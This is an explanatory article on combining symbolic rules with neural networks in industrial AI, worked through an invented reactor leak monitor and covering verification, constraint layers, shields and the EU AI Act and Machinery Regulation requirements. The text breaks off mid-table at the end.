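# Combining symbolic reasoning and learned components for trustworthy industrial AI

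## What it means to combine symbolic reasoning and learned components

Industrial artificial intelligence is software that helps people design, run and maintain physical equipment. For example, it diagnoses faults in gearboxes, works out which parts fit together in a custom-built machine, or warns an operator that a pump is wearing out. Much of this software now contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. This is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Other parts of the same software are symbolic, meaning they work on explicit statements that a person can read, such as rules, equations, plans or programs.

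*Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (Valerio, Kogler and colleagues, 2026) describes product configurators, which turn a customer's requirements into a specification a factory can build. Companies in power generation, factory automation and other fields have run these programs on symbolic rules and constraints for decades. A newer approach combines such rules with neural networks, in the hope that the resulting system will deserve the trust that a network alone does not.

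### A plant monitor

Take an invented example. A pump drives coolant around a chemical reactor, and sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and vibration once a second. A neural network takes in the last minute of measurements and reports whether the reactor is overheating and whether the coolant circuit has a leak. A process engineer has written one rule to act on those reports:

overheating ∨ leak ⟹ shutdown

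The sign ∨ stands for "or" and ⟹ for "requires". "Overheating" and "leak" are concepts, the symbols that the network extracts from raw input and passes to the rule. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example with the same structure, in which networks check a dashcam image for a red light or a car in front, and a rule requires braking if either is there.

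The network handles patterns that nobody knows how to write down as rules. A small leak may show up as a slight loss of pressure together with a change in vibration, and the pattern shifts with the load on the pump. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2026) reviews five years of research on forecasting equipment failures and finds that data-driven methods are generally more accurate than systems built on expert rules, and can pick up patterns that experts miss. But an inspector can read the rule in a few seconds, and an engineer can change it in an afternoon without retraining anything. The rule also covers a leak and an overheating reactor at the same moment, even if the two never occurred together in the training data.

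### How each part fails alone

Suppose the training data came from a winter when the plant ran at half load, and in August the plant runs at full load. Every temperature is higher and the pump shakes more, so the network may report "overheating" for a healthy reactor. It may also miss a real leak, because the pressure loss that marked a leak at half load looks different at full load. Researchers on fault diagnosis treat such changes as normal. According to *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026), load, surroundings and the age of the equipment all change the data, and unforeseen conditions keep appearing after deployment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, likewise start from the finding that such changes can significantly degrade a diagnostic model. Both papers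 raise the problem to introduce a remedy, but Hamilton and Ali's review also lists it among the main obstacles to adoption.

Part of the explanation is that a network mostly learns statistical correlations between signals and does not represent what causes what, as *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) points out. Unusual readings can come from a changed operating point or a fault, and correlations learned at one operating point do not reliably distinguish the two at another.

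Without the network, the engineer has to write rules directly on the sensor readings. Hamilton and Ali give a typical example: HighVib(m) ∧ HighTemp(m) ⟹ Fault(m), or "if machine m has high vibration and high temperature, it has a fault". Someone must decide what counts as high for each machine and load. If the temperature limit is too low, summer heat will keep setting off the alarm. The review found that rule-based systems have poor accuracy and many false positives, and need continuing attention from experts.

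Rules can also be incomplete or wrong. The monitor has no rule for a blocked valve, so it will not stop the plant if the blockage causes neither of the conditions its two concepts describe. If "shutdown" also stops the coolant pump, obeying the rule in an overheating reactor makes the emergency worse. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025), a leading advocate of combining the two approaches, accepts that data will sometimes contradict the rules and that people cannot assume the rules always hold.

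The combined system can still fail when the network is wrong. If the network misses a leak, it marks both concepts as false, so the rule requires no action and the plant keeps running, even though the rule was applied correctly to the inputs it received. Much of the debate about neurosymbolic systems concerns this kind of failure.

Valerio and colleagues at Siemens report a comparable split in product configuration. They tried large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, as configurators. The models invented product features, gave real features illegal values, proposed machines that no factory could build, and sometimes produced a valid machine that the customer had not asked for. They judge that language models alone are good at matching what the customer wants, but increasingly bad at using only real features, giving them legal values and proposing buildable machines as the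 product model grows. A purely symbolic configurator typically guarantees those last three, but the customer has to state requirements in a formal language or click through an interface. The evaluations were internal and the paper gives no figures from them, so this is only an informed practitioner's account.

### Neurosymbolic and hybrid systems

In the broad sense, a neurosymbolic system is any system whose output depends on both a neural network and a symbolic component. The plant monitor is an example because the shutdown command depends on both the network's output and the engineer's rule.

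Researchers do not agree on anything much tighter. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems with no generally accepted formal definition. They prefer a strict reading, in which the symbolic side must involve logical reasoning and the join must be principled, and they propose a definition of their own. A neurosymbolic model has a logic, which determines which states of affairs satisfy a statement, and a belief, usually a neural network's, which gives each state of affairs a weight. Inference multiplies the two and adds up the results:

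F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Here φ is the statement in question, ω runs over the possible states of affairs, l is the logic and b the belief. (The general version has an integral in place of the sum.) Suppose the monitor's network gives overheating a probability of 0.3 and a leak a probability of 0.1, and φ is "overheating or leak":

| Overheating | Leak | Belief b | Logic l |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 |
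| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1 |

The last three rows add up to 0.37, the probability that the rule requires a shutdown. The arithmetic is exact, but a symbolic calculation can still give a wrong result if its inputs or assumptions are wrong. This one assumes that the two faults are independent, and in a real plant they are not, because a leak drains coolant and the reactor then heats up. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40, depending on how often the two faults occur together.

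Hybrid AI is the broader industrial term for data-driven AI combined with any explicit model, including physical equations. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the standard example of a bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow. The mass-balance equations are fixed, while the cells' growth rate is learned from data and inserted into them. A hybrid version of the plant monitor would use a known equation for heat flow from reactor to coolant and learn from data how much dirt in the pipes slows that flow. It would not need any if-then rules. Samadi and Schuppert argue that engineers can rewrite any such model in De Smet and De Raedt's terms, with the equations as the logic and the learned parts as the belief. If they are right, the distinction between hybrid and neuro-symbolic AI comes in good part from the separate histories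 of two research communities.

### Specifications, robustness and verification

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) gives examples for safety (the system never enters an unsafe state) and for performance (it reaches a desired state within a given time). For the plant monitor, one specification might be "whenever the network reports a leak, the shutdown command follows within one second". Another might be "whenever the circuit leaks, the shutdown command follows within one second". An engineer can prove that the system meets the first by inspecting the rule and the code that runs it. Inspecting the rule can't prove that the system meets the second, because the second is about the coolant and not the network's report.

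For neural networks, researchers mostly work with a narrower kind of specification called local robustness, which requires the output for a given input to stay the same under every small change to that input. A network f is locally robust at input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no measurement differs from x by more than ε, the perturbation size. For example, if ε is 2 °C and the reactor's three thermometers read 80, 81 and 83 °C, the monitor must give the same report as long as each reading stays within 2 °C of its original value.

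Robustness in this sense means only that the network's answer stays constant. A network that reported "no leak" for every sensor reading would be perfectly robust but useless. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) therefore also requires the constant answer to be correct.

Testing cannot cover the infinitely many combinations of readings within two degrees. Engineers can search for a combination that flips the report, but as Kaulen and colleagues point out, such searches are heuristic and may miss one. Verification means proving that no such combination exists. A network's certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which this proof succeeds.

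How far to rely on a verifier, the program that looks for the proof, depends on whether it is sound and complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in a finite time. Say the monitor reports a leak whenever an internal score is above zero, and the lowest score anywhere within the two degrees is 0.4. The report is then robust, and a complete verifier will eventually prove it. But the general problem is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow explosively with the size of the network. A faster method, called a relaxation, is sound but incomplete. It computes only a guaranteed lower bound on the score, and if that bound is −0.1, it has to return "unknown" even though the property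 is true.

Soundness matters more for safety, and the field's annual competition is scored accordingly. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) award 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, give none for "unknown", and deduct 150 for a wrong result.

### Why industry combines them

Fault data are scarce because operators repair equipment before it breaks. Hamilton and Ali call the shortage of authentic run-to-failure data the greatest single threat to predictive maintenance. The plant monitor collects 86,400 readings a day from every sensor but may record two leaks a year. A network therefore has very few examples of leaks to learn from, whereas an equation for the coolant's mass balance needs none.

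Industry also has a great deal of knowledge already written down. A configurator at Siemens, for example, draws on a knowledge base of hundreds of features and rules. Using these directly makes more sense than discarding them and hoping that a network relearns them from examples.

The remaining reason is that companies own a product for years, and during that time they need to control what their software does and change it cheaply. If a regulator lowers the permitted reactor temperature, the owner of the plant monitor would much rather edit a line than collect new data and retrain the model.

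Hamilton and Ali list three drawbacks of combining symbolic reasoning with learned components: more complex design, a need for expertise in several kinds of modelling at once, and the difficulty of merging outputs that disagree.

### What industrial software already does

In August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues, mostly from universities but also from Samsung and Lockheed Martin, published a framework that places AI systems along four dimensions (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning). They observe that mature software products seldom consist of one neural network. Hand-written "glue code" around the networks enforces logical requirements and holds domain knowledge. Industry developed this pattern over about a decade, largely apart from academic research on neurosymbolic AI, because it needed control, flexibility and affordable maintenance. Chiatti and colleagues call these architectures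 implicitly neurosymbolic, and they concede that companies have shipped products without formal methods. They offer no survey to support their observation about mature products, though it is consistent with those industry needs.

Counting a network wrapped in ordinary code as neurosymbolic also complicates the case for neurosymbolic AI, because industry would then have run such systems for years. Yet according to the paper itself, industrial pipelines assembled from ad-hoc modules have no formal guarantees on their overall behaviour and let errors pass from one module to the next. Trust therefore has to depend on how the parts are joined and what has been shown about the combined system, not just on the presence of symbols.

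### The claim and the evidence for it

Advocates claim that adding symbolic components to a learned system makes it more trustworthy, a term that has its own requirements in law and safety engineering. Chiatti and colleagues call the combination crucial to trustworthy systems. Valerio and colleagues see it as a path to configurators that are "reliable by design", but acknowledge that its use at industrial scale is still at an early stage.

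Four kinds of evidence are relevant to the claim, and in principle any of them could exist for the plant monitor. A mathematician might prove that no sensor error below a certain size changes the shutdown decision. A laboratory might test the monitor on noisy or unfamiliar readings and compare its number of mistakes with that of a network working alone. The plant's owner might report fewer false alarms after a year of use. The developers might record which tests the monitor passed at each stage, from first prototype to live operation.

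## How the symbolic and learned parts are joined

The plant monitor joins its two parts in about the simplest way possible, by applying a rule to the network's output. An engineer could instead use the rule while training the network, build it into the network's last layer, or leave the network unchanged and check its output against the rule. All of these designs can use the same rule, but only some prevent the finished system from breaking it, while the rest make violations less frequent.

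### A network finds concepts and rules reason over them

In the current monitor, the engineer's knowledge is in the rule, outside the network. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) lists this arrangement as one of six types in a widely used classification by Henry Kautz. In the systems Kautz had in mind, both halves are trained together. The training procedure compares the final decision with the correct one and passes the error back through the rules to the network. An engineer can also train the network alone, on recordings that somebody has marked "leak" or "no leak", and add the rules afterwards.

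Either way, the decision is guaranteed to follow from the reported concepts. For rules as simple as the monitor's, an engineer can check this with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. A table for two concepts has four rows, but one for thirty has about a billion. Rules that range over objects ("every machine with high vibration needs an inspection") belong to first-order logic. No algorithm can decide validity for every statement in that logic, so engineers depend on tools that succeed in many cases but not all.

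A conclusion can still be false when the reasoning is valid. Renkhoff and colleagues give the example "all animals are birds, all dogs are animals, therefore all dogs are birds", which is valid but has a false first premise. Likewise, the monitor's guarantee holds only if the network's concepts are correct and the rules are true of the plant.

### A rule becomes a training penalty

Training works by lowering a number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. An engineer can add a second term that grows when the outputs are likely to break a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define such a term, up to a constant factor, as

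L(α, p) = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

Here α is the rule and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to output i. The sum runs over every combination of outputs that satisfies the rule. Within each combination, the first product covers the outputs that are true and the second covers those that are false. The sum is therefore the probability of satisfying the rule, the same kind of calculation that gave 0.37 for the monitor earlier. Training then lowers

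existing loss + w · L(α, p)

where the weight w sets how much the rule counts against the data.

In a simple variant of the monitor, the network itself outputs two probabilities, one that the circuit is leaking and one that the plant should shut down. The rule is leak ⟹ shutdown, and for some set of readings the network outputs 0.8 for a leak and 0.4 for shutdown.

| Leak | Shutdown | Probability | Rule |
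|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | satisfied |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | satisfied |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | broken |
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | satisfied |

The three satisfying rows add up to 0.52, so the penalty is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. If training raises the shutdown probability to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.08. If training instead leaves the shutdown probability at 0.4 and lowers the leak probability to 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.06. A network can therefore avoid most of the penalty by no longer reporting leaks. Only the ordinary loss on labelled leaks counteracts this, and this plant has very few labelled examples of leaks.

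A penalty can make a network follow a rule more often, but it does not guarantee that the network will. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a network received a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two points. The rule required the marked connections to form a valid path. The penalty raised the share of valid paths on test examples from 6.99% to 69.89%, which still left about 30% of outputs invalid. The share of entirely correct paths rose from 5.62% to 28.51%, while the share of individually correct connections fell slightly. In a second test, where a network had to rank four types of sushi by a person's preferences, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose hard rules and simple networks to make the effect visible, so better networks may well do better.

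The violations that remained in those tests are to be expected, because the penalty acts only on the training examples and the running system does not check the rule. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that adding constraints to training drastically raised the share of predictions that met them. The paper does not treat this as a guarantee, so it also aims to verify the trained network formally.

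### An output layer makes rule-breaking outputs impossible

The same rule can go into the last layer of the network, where it stays active after training. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compute the probability of a combination of outputs y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

The factor q is the probability from the learned part. The factor c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities sum to one.

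When the monitor outputs 0.8 for a leak and 0.4 for a shutdown, the layer changes the probability of the forbidden row (a leak and no shutdown) from 0.48 to zero and divides the others by 0.52. "Leak and shutdown" gets 0.62, "neither" gets 0.23 and "shutdown without a leak" gets 0.15, so the system reports a leak and shuts the plant down. A network trained with the penalty may produce the same 0.8 and 0.4 on an unfamiliar input. If the software then acts only on outputs above 0.5, it will report a leak and keep the plant running.

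The layer does not always resolve a conflict the way an engineer would. Suppose the probability of a leak is 0.6 and the probability of a shutdown is 0.1. The forbidden row, a leak without a shutdown, has a probability of 0.54. After the layer removes that row, "no leak and no shutdown" has a probability of 0.78, so the output satisfies the rule because it no longer reports a leak. An engineer who wants the plant to shut down whenever a leak is probable has to decide whether there is a leak first and then apply the rule to that decision, as the original monitor does.

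Every output is guaranteed to satisfy the rule, and Ahmed and colleagues report perfect compliance in their experiments. For this to work in practice, the rule must be a logical formula over discrete outputs, perhaps with some discrete inputs, and it must compile into a structure, called a circuit, that is small enough to evaluate quickly.

For continuous outputs such as a valve setting, the equivalent is a layer that moves the output into the permitted range. Suppose the limit is 80% open and the network outputs 83%. The layer changes the output to 80%. The penalty that *HardNet* (2024) uses for comparison squares the 3-point excess and multiplies it by a chosen weight, but leaves the valve at 83%. Enforcing one limit is easy, but enforcing many interacting nonlinear limits is harder. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles that case by correcting the output in repeated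 small steps. It proves that the result can come as close to full compliance as the user likes, provided that the constraints meet certain regularity conditions.

The best direct comparison between penalties and enforced outputs is a driving study, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). *ROAD-R* adds 243 rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time", to 22 annotated road videos. Six standard models trained on the videos without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Giunchiglia and colleagues then gave each model a penalty in training, a correction of its outputs, or both. Only the correction guaranteed that the outputs would follow the rules. The best system used both and never broke a rule. Its accuracy score at the more lenient of two settings was 31.81 out of 100, compared with 30.78 for the same model without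 rules.

### A shield or fallback controller overrides the learned part

A shield is separate from the network and checks or restricts its actions. Shields are common in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. Renkhoff and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. One placed after the controller checks each chosen action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, changing as little as possible. One placed before the controller lets it choose only from safe actions.

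Designers generate the shield from a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time, such as "The coolant pump never stops while the reactor is above 90 °C." Chiatti and colleagues also use the term "shield layers" for output layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability. Unlike those layers, a run-time shield needs no access to the network's insides and can take into account an action's effects a minute later.

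A fallback controller is a blunter approach. For example, a learned controller might vary the pump's speed to save electricity, with a conventional controller ready to take over and run the pump at full speed. If the reactor can heat up by 1 °C a second, full cooling takes ten seconds to have any effect, and the temperature limit is 90 °C, the handover has to happen by 80 °C. If it happened at 85 °C, the reactor could pass the limit before the cooling took effect.

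A shield or a fallback guarantees that the plant stays within the specification however bad the learned controller is. This guarantee holds only if the override has an accurate reading of the plant's state and a correct model of how the plant responds, and if a safe action exists whenever it has to step in. If the thermometer reads ten degrees low, for example, the fallback takes over late.

Overriding a controller might also make it perform worse. Renkhoff and colleagues report that REVEL, a framework that keeps a shield in place while the controller learns, did better than a standard unconstrained method in 7 of 10 benchmarks, but better than a method that puts the constraints into training in only 4. The methods differ in more than the shield, so these counts do not isolate the shield's effect on performance.

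### A physical model processes the data before a small network

Instead of checking what comes out of the network, an engineer can change what goes in. In the plant, coolant that enters a closed circuit must either leave it or collect in it. A few lines of code can subtract outflow and storage from inflow and pass the difference to the network. At full load, with 50.0 litres a second entering and 48.8 leaving, the difference is 1.2. At half load, with 25.0 entering and 23.8 leaving, it is again 1.2. The raw readings of a leak change with the load, which is what misled the monitor trained in winter, but here the difference does not. (The bioreactor described earlier works the other way round: a learned growth rate feeds the equations.)

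The equation encodes the knowledge. It guarantees that the network's input is the mass balance of the measured flows, but not that the network classifies that input correctly. A network with one informative input can be much smaller than one that has to learn the mass balance, and small networks are far easier to verify.

Physics can also be built into a network through a training penalty or through its architecture. Chiatti and colleagues mention Hamiltonian networks, whose structure makes them obey a conservation law. They add that all such assurances depend on the assumed structure being correct, and weaken when some of the physics is missing. For example, if the plant's inflow meter reads 2% high at full load, the calculation shows a loss of one litre a second from a circuit that has no leak.

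### A network proposes and a checker decides

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A neural network suggests the steps. Chiatti and colleagues point out that nobody can explain why it suggests a particular step, but that this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. The knowledge is in the checker and the formal statement of the problem, and any proof the checker accepts is guaranteed to prove that statement.

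Language models that write programs or plans follow the same pattern, though the checks vary widely in strength. A compiler shows that a program is well formed. Unit tests show that it gives the right results in the tested cases, and only formal verification shows that it meets a specification in all cases. In an industrial configurator, a constraint solver could reject every design that cannot be built, but it would still accept a buildable machine that the customer did not ask for.

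The check also has to be compulsory, which isn't guaranteed when the language model chooses which tools to call. Chiatti and colleagues describe that choice as brittle and warn that an early mistake can cascade through later steps. The surrounding process has to tolerate rejections as well. A mathematician can wait for another attempt, but a reactor that needs a command within one second can't, so systems like this need a safe default for when nothing passes the check.

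### Comparing designs with the RAIL principles

These designs differ in more than their guarantees. Chiatti and colleagues compare systems along four scales, whose initials give their framework the name RAIL.

| Principle | What the scale describes | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | how explicit the steps of inference are | implicit pattern matching | formal logic |
| Assurances | how firmly the system meets its requirements | needs outside validation | verified by design |
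| Interfacing | the form in which people and the system exchange knowledge | a network's internal numbers | symbols with fixed meanings |
| Learning | what shapes the system's behaviour | hand-written knowledge only | knowledge that evolves through continual learning |

Comparing designs on these scales suggests that stronger assurances need more explicit reasoning, according to Chiatti and colleagues. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, respects the rules of the game, while AlphaProof produces proofs that a machine can check. Chiatti and colleagues also find that people can add knowledge to such systems far more easily than they can get explanations from them. For example, a user can give AlphaProof a new lemma but can't learn why it proposed one of its own. They note that purely symbolic interfaces can make it harder for a network to learn.

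RAIL is not yet finished as a tool for choosing between two designs. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative, and that practical use would require operational criteria, formal definitions and concrete metrics. The gap is evident on the assurances scale, which matters most for trust. They place training penalties in the middle of this scale alongside output layers that give violations zero probability, although penalties leave violations possible and the output layers exclude them. Such an output layer arguably belongs at the far end, since its requirement is part of the architecture. Two engineers could also place the same monitor differently, and the framework gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

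An older division, which Renkhoff and colleagues take from a 2021 survey by Yu and others, looks only at which part helps which:

- In *learning for reasoning*, the network serves a symbolic problem solver, either by turning raw data into symbols or by narrowing the solver's search. The original plant monitor and AlphaProof both fit here.
- In *reasoning for learning*, the network solves the problem and the symbolic part guides its training or restricts its outputs. Penalties and output layers both belong here.
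- In *learning-reasoning*, each part feeds the other.

This scheme is easier to apply than RAIL, but its categories do not correspond to guarantees either. Renkhoff and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, in how they classify shields. They count a shield in front of the controller as reasoning for learning and one behind it as learning for reasoning, or as learning-reasoning if the controller learns that the shield has replaced its action. The shield keeps the same unsafe actions from reaching the plant in all three arrangements.

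### Integrated systems or separate modules

The main practical dispute, which neither scheme settles, is how tightly to join the parts. Chiatti and colleagues want closer integration. They object that in today's industrial software the hand-written code around the networks is not differentiable, meaning that a training procedure cannot calculate how a small change upstream would alter the final result. They say this code is excluded from learning. Training therefore cannot take into account which of the network's errors matter to the final decision. They propose replacing such code with differentiable versions, for instance a penalty in place of a pre-processing script, or a differentiable reasoner in place of hand-written output corrections.

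Rules appear to help a network learn, at least when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with a penalty for breaking the rule that exactly one of the ten digits is correct. It reached 98.38% accuracy, compared with 78.46% for a network that ignored the unlabelled images. Most of this gain did not need the rule, because a term that only rewarded confident answers reached 96.27%. That weakens the case for using such rules in industry, where labelled faults are rare. When every image was labelled, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

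Making rules differentiable can also distort them. One common method replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1, so two equivalent ways of writing a rule can give different results. Xu and colleagues tried two such versions of the "exactly one digit" rule. The first always equalled 1, whatever the network's output, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either. Their own penalty avoids the problem by calculating the exact probability that the rule is satisfied, which is computationally hard for some rules.

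A more basic objection to the proposed replacements is that a penalty would only make illegal outputs less likely, whereas a hand-written correction, though crude, can guarantee that they are blocked. A differentiable method can keep this guarantee. The output layer of Ahmed and colleagues trains together with the network and still excludes every violation. But the layer deletes whatever probability the network gives to forbidden outputs, so training never corrects that probability. If a regulator later permits one of those outputs, the network's estimate for it will be untrained, and the engineer will have to retrain and test the network again.

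Separate modules have the advantage here because an engineer can change either the rule or the network without changing the other. Giunchiglia and colleagues similarly point out that a company can correct the outputs of a model it already has without modifying the model, even if it can't see how the model works.

Modular designs help with certification, but proofs about the symbolic and learned parts do not amount to a proof about the whole system unless someone can also reason about how the parts are connected. Renkhoff and colleagues find that existing methods can partly verify the two parts separately, and that some of the more entangled designs need adapted or entirely new methods. Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of a seminar held in July 2025, treat the right degree of coupling as an open question. They want a theory that derives the properties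 of a whole system from its components and the way they fit together. They assess six groups of earlier classifications and rate only one as compositional in this sense, and that one is not formal.

An engineer who has to decide now can avoid much of the dispute by treating training and operation as separate questions. The rule can act as a penalty in training, where it may reduce the need for labelled data and improve accuracy, and a separate component can enforce it in operation. The best system in the driving experiments did both, but that is one study on one dataset, with an accuracy gain of about a point. Chiatti and colleagues offer no measurements for the tighter integration they recommend. Until someone provides them, the case for keeping at least the final check separate looks stronger for anyone who must maintain and certify the product for years.

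### Unwritten rules and wrong perceptions

However the symbolic and learned parts are joined, a guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote. Giunchiglia and colleagues say that their 243 rules are incomplete. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also left out the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some annotators had mistakenly labelled road users that way. A system can therefore satisfy all 243 rules and still report that a cyclist is moving in both directions.

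Predictions that satisfy every rule can still be wrong. For example, the rules allow a system to report a green light when the light is red. The 41 labels in the driving data allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules exclude all but 4,985,868 of them, but nearly all of the remaining combinations are wrong for any given road user. A system can therefore satisfy every rule on every prediction and still score 31.81 out of 100.

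Rules that act on a network's concepts and shields that act on an estimate of the plant's state are the most exposed to this, because their guarantees depend on what the system perceives. For example, adding a shield to the plant monitor would not catch a leak that the network missed. If the shield receives the same report as the rule, both will allow the plant to keep running. A second pressure sensor would help if the first had failed, but not if the readings were good and the network misread them.

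## What trustworthiness requires of an industrial system

The plant monitor could apply its rule perfectly and still be unfit for use if it misses small leaks, stops reporting when a sensor cable breaks, or shuts down the plant without recording why. "Trustworthy" is too vague for an inspector to test, so engineers and lawmakers work with narrower properties: correct function, robustness, safe failure, explanation, human oversight, security and traceability. A symbolic component can help with all seven, but it helps with some far more than others.

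### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy for a particular use if it meets the requirements of that use. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude people have toward a system. An operator trusts a monitor when she acts on its reports without checking them, and she can be wrong to do so.

If the monitor catches both leaks in a typical year but also raises one false alarm a week, only 2 of its 54 alarms are real, and the operators may well start to ignore them. At another plant, no leak has happened since the company installed the monitor, so nobody knows whether it works, even though it has never raised an alarm and everybody likes it.

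*EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from HaDEA, the EU agency that manages digital research grants, describes six projects. One, TRUMAN, aims among other things to increase users' trust in AI systems, while another, FAITH, is developing a framework for assessing trustworthiness. A developer could increase users' trust in a system without establishing that it is trustworthy. This is a particular risk with neurosymbolic systems, because people can read the rules but not the network. An operator who sees "leak ⟹ shutdown" may trust the monitor more, even though she cannot tell from the rule how often the network misses a leak.

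### Seven properties and what rules add to them

EU law now requires most of these properties. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes these requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many AI components that protect people from dangerous equipment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act sets out general ethical principles and makes some of them binding for such systems. The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) adds requirements for machines.

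Correct function means that the system does its job. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metric used to measure it. The Act sets no figure. The choice of metric matters because, if the coolant circuit leaks for two hours a year, a monitor that never reports a leak is still right 99.98% of the time. A rule can act only on the leaks that the monitor reports.

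Robustness has a wider meaning in law than in most neural network research, which studies local robustness. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system and its surroundings. Rules can catch crude problems, such as a thermometer reading that jumps by 40 °C in a second. They are little help when the plant moves from half load to full load, because each reading still looks plausible.

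A system fails safely if a breakdown leaves the equipment in a harmless state. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. The Machinery Regulation is stricter and requires that neither a fault in a control system's hardware or logic nor an error in that logic lead to a hazardous situation. Symbolic components probably contribute most to failing safely. A few lines of code can shut the plant down whenever the network sends no report for two seconds. However, this code will not react if the network keeps sending wrong reports, and it only works where shutting down is safe, which is not the case for some chemical processes.

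The regulation's requirement on explanation applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". Chiatti and colleagues treat this as communication from the system to the user, which the user must be able to understand. The monitor's rule explains that the plant is stopping because there is a leak, but not why the network reported one, since that reason remains in the network's adjustable numbers.

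Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Named concepts help because an operator who sees a dry floor can dispute the label "leak", which she couldn't do with a vector of 512 numbers. They don't give her more time, however, and if a reactor is heating up fast she may have ten seconds to look, think and act.

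Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a network learns) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake). Nobody can poison a hand-written rule through the training data, but a rule that is easy for an engineer to change is also easy for an intruder to change. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires machines to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption and to collect evidence of any intervention in the software. It also prohibits the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. Even with these protections, the rule does not guard against an attacker who feeds false pressure readings to the network.

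Traceability means that an investigator can later reconstruct what the system did and who had changed it. Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires records of interventions and of new versions of safety software to remain available for five years. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, it requires data on the software's safety-related decisions to remain available for one year. Symbols make such a log readable, with entries like "14:03:07, leak reported, rule 1, shutdown". To find out why the network reported the leak, the investigator also needs the raw readings and the exact version of the network. One sensor read once a second produces about 31.5 million readings a year, which take up little storage, but a year of video from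 a dozen cameras takes up much more.

### Which law applies, and from when

As of October 2026, none of these provisions applies yet. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They were postponed because technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late, according to the law's official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

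The Omnibus sets two dates, and how they affect the plant monitor depends on what it protects.

| The monitor is a safety component of | How the high-risk duties reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
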